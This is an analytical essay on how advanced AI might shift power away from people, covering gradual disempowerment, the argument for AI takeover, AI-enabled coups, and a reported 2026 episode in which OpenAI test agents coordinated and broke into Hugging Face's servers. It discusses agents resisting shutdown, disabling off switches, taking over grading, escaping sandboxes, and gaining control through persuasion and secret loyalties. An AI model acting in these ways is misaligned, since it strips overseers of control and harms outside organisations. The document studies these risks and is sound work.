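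Policing may matter more than taxes or paperwork. A government needs thousands of willing people to crush a protest. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the commandos who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones would not have refused unless their developers had trained them to, and cameras that recognise faces need far fewer watchers than a secret police force does.

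Armies' need for soldiers has given ordinary people similar power over the state. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. An army of drones needs technicians and factories but not mass conscription. Still, this history is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and has relied on volunteers and advanced weapons ever since, without taking the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted. People can often keep a right after the original reason for granting it has gone.

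The loss of human control over military systems would also be hard to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that each decrease in control may be too subtle to notice until people have already given up their authority. It suggests following the same systems over years to look for a trend, but says researchers first need a clear formal definition of what they are looking for.

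Pensioners are the best counterexample to the premise that states serve people because they need them. The US government spent $1,575 billion on Social Security, its public pension scheme, in fiscal 2025, more than a fifth of its total spending. Most retired people do little paid work and no army will call them up, but they vote, and politicians are afraid of them. A defender of the argument can reply that workers have reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and that no country has tried to run a democracy in which nearly everyone is in the pensioners' position. Still, the example shows that votes can protect people whose labour a state no longer needs, at least while a working majority supports the arrangement.

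### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look for evidence in countries that already depend little on their people's work. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a natural resource, usually oil, instead of taxing its citizens' earnings. Better schools don't increase oil production, so the state's rulers have less reason to build them. Drago and Laine predict that states and firms living on income from AI will have the same incentive to neglect people. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that stay poor despite great mineral wealth.

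Drago and Laine expect the resource curse from AI to be stronger than the one from oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, but AI could replace those workers too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries while they can. Drago and Laine propose using tax records as a warning sign. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and they would worry if AI companies began to provide a similar share in rich countries.

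Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per head a year between 1995 and 2014, and in each country, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the wealth.

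Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. An autocrat who fears a revolt will spend money to prevent one. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that it would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. If they are right, a state that no longer needs taxes from its people may still treat them well until it can also do without human police and soldiers.

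Democracies may fare better. Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair and applies to most pairs of oil states. If the comparison does hold, it suggests that the United States and most other rich democracies would fare better, because they resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea.

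Some versions of the comparison are wrong. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The paper's proposal, a tax on the tokens (small pieces of text) that a language model reads and writes, doesn't depend on this mistake. The paper urges governments to pass the tax soon, while they still need workers' support and so have a reason to look after them.

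AI also differs from oil in that a model loses much of its value when a rival sells a better one for less, while an oilfield keeps its value if a neighbour digs a well. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers as lower prices and leave the owners with thin profits. The resource curse argument therefore also has to assume that a few firms or states keep enough of a lead to charge well above their costs.

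### How far machines have replaced people

The claim that machines will become a cheaper substitute for human labour is a forecast, and so far they have replaced few people. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm may use AI without replacing anybody. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported finding no widespread displacement of US workers that same month. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Firms may be automating junior work first, although a hiring slump with another cause could produce a similar gap.

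Governments also still rely on taxing workers. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 member countries in 2024, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour. Social security contributions rose as a share of the economy in 26. Corporate income tax made up 11.9% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*.

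US corporate income tax revenue fell from 3.5% of the economy in 1962 to an estimated 1.2% in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) reports that by May, receipts from individual income and payroll taxes were higher than a year earlier, while corporate receipts were lower. The office forecasts that income and payroll taxes will still provide 83% of federal revenue in 2036.

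These figures count against the idea that rich states already resemble oil states. They are poor evidence about what machines can do, because tax shares also depend on what politicians choose to tax. If AI companies' profits soared and a government barely taxed them, it would still rely on taxes from workers, even as workers produced a smaller share of the country's income.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model this problem for the European Union. Suppose labour receives a share *s* of national income, and governments tax labour income at rate *t* and capital income at a lower rate *k*. Income taxes then raise *ts* + *k*(1 − *s*) as a share of national income. For each percentage point of national income that shifts from workers to owners of capital, the state loses *t* − *k* of that point. At hypothetical rates of 40% and 20%, a shift of five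 percentage points costs the state 1% of national income.

In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. The economy grows by 12%, and if public services keep up with demand, the budget deficit rises by nearly one percentage point of national income. It rises more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because the gap between labour and capital taxes differs between countries. If governments hold public services at their old level instead, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. This reduction disappears if foreigners own the capital, because the income then leaves the country and is not subject to the consumption tax, and may not be subject to the capital tax either. A country that rents its AI from abroad would have reason to worry about this.

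The model describes an early stage of automation, in which everyone still has a job and wages rise. It does not show states losing their need for workers, but it does show how that might happen. A government whose revenue lags behind its commitments has to cut spending or find new revenue, and the obvious source is the owners of machines. The more it collects from them, the less it depends on everyone else. Bastani and colleagues do not predict whether governments will cut spending or seek new revenue.

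### Whether people would keep something to sell

Economists have an old reason, the principle of comparative advantage, to doubt that machines could make people useless. Even if machines were better at every job, it would be more profitable to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. For the same reason, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary.

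Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find some work, but not that it pays enough to live on. Suppose a machine does a clerk's job for $2 an hour and anyone can add more machines at that price. No employer will pay a clerk much more than $2 an hour, however well clerical work suits people compared with other jobs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still needs one because she cannot copy herself. If scarce chips or electricity limited the number of machines in the same way, people would keep better-paid work.

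People would also do well as long as there were essential jobs that machines could not do. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, every task is essential and only people can do some of them, which is one reason wages rise. As machines make everything else cheap, labour-intensive services such as teaching and nursing become relatively expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Strikes by workers in those jobs might become more powerful. These workers are protected only until machines can do their jobs as well, so the disagreement is partly about how complete automation will be.

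Some jobs may stay human because customers prefer it. Drago and Laine discuss teachers, since many parents would not want a machine to watch their children all day. But parents without wages couldn't pay a teacher, and a state that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay one. A preference for human teachers protects their jobs only if the people who hold it still have money or political power.

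Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but the argument does not require the change to be fast. Employment data could also miss the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines working alone. If such teams win business because they are faster, while the AI's suggestions steadily move their work away from what the human members value, people would lose influence without losing their jobs.

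### Legal rights and loyal machines

The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, is that people would keep their property even if machines replaced their labour. If machines did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have capable AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

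Defenders of the argument reply that the value of property depends on the state enforcing ownership rights. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a person who lives on dividends in a fully automated economy has nothing to fall back on if the government changes the rules. Everyone would therefore depend more on the state while it depended less on them. The objection also applies only to people who own something. A retired dentist with a share portfolio might do very well, but a warehouse worker with $900 in the bank would need other people's votes or charity.

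Legal authority can likewise outlast the power it once carried. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no real say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Ministers and shareholders could end up in a similar position. But English kings lost their power in open conflict. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. The precedent shows that people can keep a title after losing its power, but it gives little support to the idea that they wouldn't notice the loss.

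Another possible defence is to give every citizen an AI system loyal to her. It could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, tell her which clause would cut her pension and draft her objection. Kulveit and colleagues themselves consider such AI delegates as a remedy. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI systems could increase people's effective control, because the systems would be more competent and less selfish than people.

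Delegates would help most with the loss of understanding. They would help less with the loss of bargaining power, since a citizen can understand how a law harms her and still be unable to stop it. Rich people and large firms could also afford more computing power and so stronger delegates. These limits matter less in a country where votes still decide who governs, so delegates are more useful as a support for democracy than as a replacement for it.

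### Whether the losses would feed on one another

Most of these defences depend on another institution. Owners trust the state to protect their property, and citizens trust the press to keep the state honest. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a reply to sceptics, criticises readers for accepting the problem in the economy but refusing to consider it in politics or culture, or for leaving it to future AI to solve. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions would fail together. Firms that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would bring them friendlier laws and then more profit.

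The least familiar part of the argument concerns culture. In the past, ideas that stopped people from working, feeding themselves or raising children could not last long, because societies that held them would have failed. If machines did the work, harmful ideas could spread without that check. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this point but argues that people with money would still decide which books, films and AI companions succeeded. Defenders of the argument reply that culture shapes people's tastes. Both effects exist, and neither side has measured which is stronger.

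Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more general objection that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline, so in their account society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly long before the machines are as capable as they fear. He calls a social upheaval brought on by the expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". People have begun to notice, and in October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

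This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that people would win. A frightened government might respond to mass protests by automating its police faster. Opposition works best while people still have labour to withhold, so the outcome could depend on when the conflict happens.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can study and correct a slow problem as it appears, unlike a sudden takeover. That holds only while the means of correction still work, and the argument from replaced labour is that they weaken over time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that they may already be weak. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions now serve people well enough for corrections to work, and questions whether a badly informed society could recognise that its institutions had stopped serving it. Nobody has identified the point after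 which recovery becomes impossible, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds among the priorities for research.

### Machines or the people who own them

A population can lose its power without any machine gaining it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of Drago and Laine's series, argues that AI able to replace labour would make those who are already powerful more effective and harder to dislodge. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. If the systems do what their owners want, the result is rule by a few people, as in Equatorial Guinea, except that the rulers would have fewer soldiers to pay. Control would stay with the owners rather than pass to the machines, because the owners could still retrain the systems or switch them off.

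*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It questions how a few dozen political leaders and company heads, each with a truthful and very capable AI adviser, could all drift into losing control when they would see it coming and have every reason to prevent it. The post is presented as rough notes, and the factor of ten is a personal judgement without a calculation behind it.

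Leaders can see a danger and still fail to agree on a response. Each might fear that a rival would use a pause to get ahead, and even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to settle who got what. Some might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if no one could control their machines afterwards.

The critique also describes the version of gradual disempowerment that its author finds most convincing. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Their systems do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and firms that give them more freedom grow faster than firms that don't. Users come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who object deploy fewer systems and so own a shrinking share of the economy, and more of the economy's output goes to purposes that nobody values. This can continue only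 if the systems stay slightly misaligned for years. The author doubts that they would, because people would have set millions of capable AI systems to work on the problem. Those systems would probably either solve it or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be takeover.

Much therefore depends on whom a government's AI systems serve. If they serve the president personally, he can rule without the officials and soldiers who might have refused him, and the country moves towards dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, they could protect it from such a president. But if no president, parliament or court could change how those systems interpreted the state's interests, their outputs would determine what any elected leader could do. Machines would then hold power even though every system was working as its designers intended.

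## The argument that AI systems would seize control

A state can become dependent on AI without any system working against it, whereas in a takeover the systems themselves seize control. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind the first popular chatbots, described a takeover in a public lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. The transcript that Christiano and Wiblin published defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now. If Donald Trump wanted to stop them, he would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

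The argument that AI systems would seize control is narrower than the general idea of machine power, because it requires the systems to have goals. A system that pursues goals may respond when people try to stop it.

The idea is old. The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

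Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six claims about the years to 2070, each assuming the ones before it. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of these flawed systems will seek power after their release and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

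A state has reason to worry about losing control of AI systems even if the loss would not be an existential catastrophe. The argument that it could lose control has five premises. First, owners build capable systems that plan towards goals. Second, training gives some of these systems goals that the owners did not intend. Third, most goals are easier to reach if a system has more resources and is not switched off. Fourth, some systems become capable of overcoming states. Fifth, people fail to correct the problem in time.

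### Whether owners will build systems that plan

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And their model is good enough for them to predict such things as what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so AlphaGo cannot represent anything outside the game as useful.

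Owners have good reasons to build systems with all three properties. A ministry would rather have software that completes a project than software that advises on each step. Planning may also be the most efficient way to get good performance, or may appear as a by-product of training for something else. Bengio adds in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that agents have immense commercial and military value, so firms will invest heavily in them. A government that held back would also have to worry about rivals building such systems.

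The main objection is that much useful work does not need such a system. Translating a document or classifying a protein does not require an understanding of power, and specialised tools might do most of what a state needs. Carlsmith took this objection seriously in 2021, partly because AI systems at the time mostly lacked these properties. Others argued that language models have no goals and only predict text.

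That objection has weakened since firms began to sell agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains the usual reply that developers now follow text prediction with training on tasks such as coding and hacking, and that this training instils goals based on success. States could still choose narrower tools for their most important functions, but they would have strong incentives not to.

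### Whether training produces unintended goals

A system can fail without being misaligned. Carlsmith gives the example of share-trading software that pursues the objective its designer intended but loses money because it wrongly expects a price to rise. A misaligned system competently does something its designer does not want. It is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

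Misalignment can arise when developers reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that earned rewards for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value collecting the keys as well. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

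Christiano's account begins with the same problem in more capable systems. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He expects remedies to help but thinks nobody can rely on them yet.

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but denies that this is enough to support the argument. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything people would lose. Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong, since language models understand moral reasons quite well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI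 model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it said no and explained why.

The answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan. It is weak evidence about what a model would do after long training for success, because a system can describe what people want and still pursue something else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, apparently to find out how the test was scored. But cheating on a test is far less extreme than accepting the end of human government in exchange for a better score. There is good evidence that AI systems can develop unintended goals, but much less evidence that those goals would be extreme enough to support a takeover.

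### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would benefit from many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) developed it. Carlsmith takes five such means from Bostrom: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system that shortens hospital waiting lists and one that designs batteries could both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

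AI systems can learn to seek resources even when developers don't reward them for it directly. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to block the entrances to their room, and to take the ramps and lock them inside before the seekers could use them. Control of the ramps helped determine who won the game.

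Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues more directly from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise its long-term reward. Cohen argues that such a system has an incentive to take complete control of its reward if it is confident it can. People could otherwise change or withdraw the reward, so the system would have to prevent them from controlling it.

Thorstad's criticism separates three claims that defenders of the thesis often run together:

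- Certain means would help to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue those means.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Each claim is much stronger than the one above it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some money, but few would commit a serious crime to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

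Carlsmith can answer part of this. His version of instrumental convergence applies only to systems that already plan towards problematic objectives, and he accepts that a good objective can rule out harmful ways of gaining power. A system with the scruples Thorstad describes would therefore not be a counterexample. But the third premise then depends heavily on the second, because if training reliably gives systems a strong aversion to overpowering people, they won't do so just because power is useful.

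The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to reach a more moderate conclusion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his finding that even if an agent's basic desires were chosen at random, they would only bias it towards particular choices, without guaranteeing them. Thorstad reports that one such bias favours keeping options open. Gallow points out that disempowering people might close options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. For example, a company that bankrupted all its suppliers would have more power over them but could buy less.

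Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which of two options gives it more power. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It is therefore more informative when a system is far stronger than people than when it has only a little more money or computing power than its rivals.

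### The theorem on power-seeking

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to establish part of the thesis mathematically. In their model, which Thorstad sets out in detail, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward *R*(*s*) in each state *s*. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it always chose the best action. They define the power of a state as:

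Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for being in its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1. A state is powerful if an agent starting there could do well under many different goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the options from one state of an agent's environment include a copy of all the options from another, the state with more options tends to have more power. Here "tends" means that if any set of rewards is reshuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the arrangements favour the state with more options as favour the other. A second theorem gives much the same result for which action is best, when each action leads to a region the agent could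 not otherwise reach.

In a simplified case, an agent must either shut down permanently or keep running and spend the rest of its time in state A or state B. The three outcomes have the values 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders. If running led to nine possible states instead of two, shutting down would be best in a tenth of the possible orders.

This result about optimal choices is valid, but it does not show that a trained AI system would resist shutdown. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 will shut down, even if most other arrangements of its values would have kept it running. Predicting what training produces requires knowing how likely each arrangement is, and developers try hard to make some much more likely than others. The theorem also applies to agents that always choose the best action, which real systems do not. Turner and colleagues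 conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless, pointless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as much the same, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown also relied on that number.

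### A system with a deadline

Critics often suggest giving AI systems only limited goals, but *The Veto Variable* argues that even a time-limited goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown before its deadline. In the kind of case the paper uses, a ministry asks a system to translate 4,000 documents by 6 p.m. on Friday, using 40 of the ministry's computers. If someone switches the system off on Thursday, it will miss the target. The argument needs no assumption about which goals are common. It establishes that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is.

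A system's incentive to disable its off switch depends partly on the risk of getting caught. Let *p* be the chance that the staff switch the system off before it finishes its task, and let *q* be the chance that they catch it disabling the switch and stop it at once. If nothing else can go wrong, the system succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *q* if it tampers, so tampering helps only if *q* is smaller than *p*. With *p* at 2% and *q* at 10%, the system has a 98% chance of success if it leaves the switch alone and a 90% chance if it tampers. If the system were capable enough to lower *q* to 1%, tampering would raise its chance of success to 99%.

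Even then, it would gain one percentage point and have no further use for control after Friday evening. Any aversion to breaking rules could outweigh that gain. Overthrowing the government would take longer than translating the documents and would not help finish the translation. The third premise is therefore weak for goals that are truly limited.

Limiting a system's goals to its current task is difficult. A ministry can write a deadline into its request, but training may have given the system a broader goal, such as scoring well on every task it ever receives. Many state functions, including air defence and tax collection, also have no deadline. A ministry could divide such work into short tasks and train the system to ignore anything beyond the current one, which researchers call myopia. Cohen counts myopia among the possible solutions but says they all appear to make systems less capable,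 so competitors would be tempted to do without them.

### Whether AI systems could overcome a state

A state has an army, police and, often, the power grid. An AI system starts with none of these, but Christiano argues that future systems could have advantages in hacking, political persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and inventing weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, there could be billions of systems in four years, all thinking faster than people and outperforming the best of them.

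AI systems could begin to seize control by working through people, before they had robots of their own. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, lists bargaining with human factions as one way a takeover could proceed. An AI agent could offer to supply a general with better intelligence than his rivals have, or pay contractors who don't know whom they are working for. Bengio describes a possible sequence in which a system first copies itself to many computers, then influences people through persuasion, threats and cyberattacks. The system would turn against people only after robotic manufacturing had reduced its need for human workers.

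People sometimes support this premise by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

A stronger objection is that AI systems need chips, electricity and people to maintain the hardware and power supply, so a system that wrecked a country's economy might soon be unable to run. This dependence offers the most protection now, and would offer less as robots took over factories and power stations. A government would also have its own AI systems to look for intruders and defend its networks, though these might be unreliable too if developers had trained them by the same methods as the systems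 they were defending against.

Christiano thinks the necessary abilities could arrive quickly because AI systems have begun to automate AI research. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems completed about 40% of them acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. Progress has been rapid, but the ability to do freelance jobs is still far from the ability to defeat an army. The argument for the fourth premise mostly extends trends into conditions that nobody has observed.

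### Whether people would correct the failure in time

Christiano's explanation of how a failure could grow begins with a system trying to get a high score. Zvi Mowshowitz spells out the reasoning in his newsletter thezvi, where he discusses a later interview with Christiano. If a task is hard enough, the surest way to score well is to take over the grading. People would object if they found out, so the system might next take over the company's computers to protect its score. To keep its hold on the company, it could then need control over anyone able to intervene from outside. Christiano thinks the July attack by OpenAI's agents followed the early part of this path. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

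Mowshowitz lists several ways in which the process could stop. The system might get its reward and have no interest in further control, or it might hold back because of the risks. People might also notice while they could still fix the problem. The step from compromising a company to conquering the world is the most speculative part of the account, and Mowshowitz suspects that many people reject it.

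Delegating work to AI systems would make it harder to correct them later. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano compared AI systems to employees. An owner can usually survive some embezzlement by replacing the staff. But if 100 billion artificial employees do nearly all the work, they may also control the means of hiring replacements. He told BetaKit in October 2026 that people would soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow, and would have to use AI systems to check other AI systems.

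People would also have to agree that something was wrong. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that there would likely be some warning signs, but that they could be ambiguous in a fast-moving situation where firms are eager to release their products. Suppose a defence ministry finds that its planning software has hidden a few errors. One adviser calls this an early sign of deception and another a bug. If switching the software off would leave the country exposed for six months, the minister has a strong incentive to believe the second adviser. Christiano adds that if a developer paused, a rival willing to go ahead might steal its model.

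AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* gives the best reply. It argues that known control methods would have prevented the July attack and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. With enough investment in better methods, usable tools and the organisational changes needed to adopt them, control could keep pace as agents become more capable. Making AI companies liable for what their agents do would give them a reason to pay for this work.

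The reply gives reason to think failure is avoidable, but it doesn't show that people will avoid it. AI as Normal Technology itself says that controlling agents is not a solved problem and that future success depends on adequate investment. Whether the fifth premise is true therefore depends a good deal on what firms and governments do and whether they act while a mistake still affects only one company.

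### Losing a system, staging a coup and overpowering every state

Discussions of takeover often mix up three different events. In one, a state loses control of its own system. Suppose the software that runs a country's ports and power stations locks out its operators, and neither the army nor the courts can regain control. A foreign government could still cut the software's network connections or bomb its data centre. Machine power, like control, has to be defined relative to a particular group of people, and here it exists only within one country.

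This has already happened to a firm on a small scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that OpenAI had lost a large part of its computing infrastructure to its agents, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. A company in that position can ask the state for help, but a state would have to ask other states, which might demand something in return or decide that an attack was safer.

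Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a different risk from AI systems seizing control themselves. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group of people seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. They are concerned about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. For example, a president might fill the army with drones that obey only him, or an engineer might train a model to work normally for the defence ministry until the head of her company gave it other orders.

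Citizens could lose as much in such a coup as in a takeover by machines, but control would pass to people. The president could still change his mind, and his drones would obey. Machines would hold power only if the systems stopped obeying him and nobody else could stop them. This could happen if the systems had only appeared loyal, or if an agent had been bargaining with the president's faction for its own purposes. The country might look the same from outside for months. An order that conflicted with the systems' goals would show whether they still obeyed him.

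In the third event, AI systems overpower all states, and no foreign army remains that could reverse the result. This is what Christiano means by a takeover, and it requires far more than people losing control of one system. The AI systems would have to defeat or win over several nuclear-armed governments already warned by earlier events, or move against all of them before any could respond.

Measures against one of these dangers can increase another. Bengio warns that if a country races to build advanced AI before its adversaries, it could raise the risk of a domestic seizure of power and of losing human control. Giving one trusted leader sole command of the most capable systems might let people shut those systems down faster in an emergency, but it would also give that leader the means to stage a coup.

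## What AI systems have done so far

In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of an AI system operating outside human control. But by the end of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute had each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside organisations without permission. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether AI systems exceed the authority their owners give them. There is less evidence on how much of their owners' work the systems now do, and much of it comes from the developers.

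### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had records of about 1,300 agents' work. OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential details, but the investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

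The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent is told about a weakness in a piece of software and must use it to retrieve a hidden item of data. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness does not lead to the data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. To measure the models' full abilities, it had also switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use.

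About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend to release that model. The rest of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI had meant each of its agents to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that all the agents used, and others answered. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and one of them gave out hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The cooperation was sometimes clumsy, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests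 to pause and were blocking its work.

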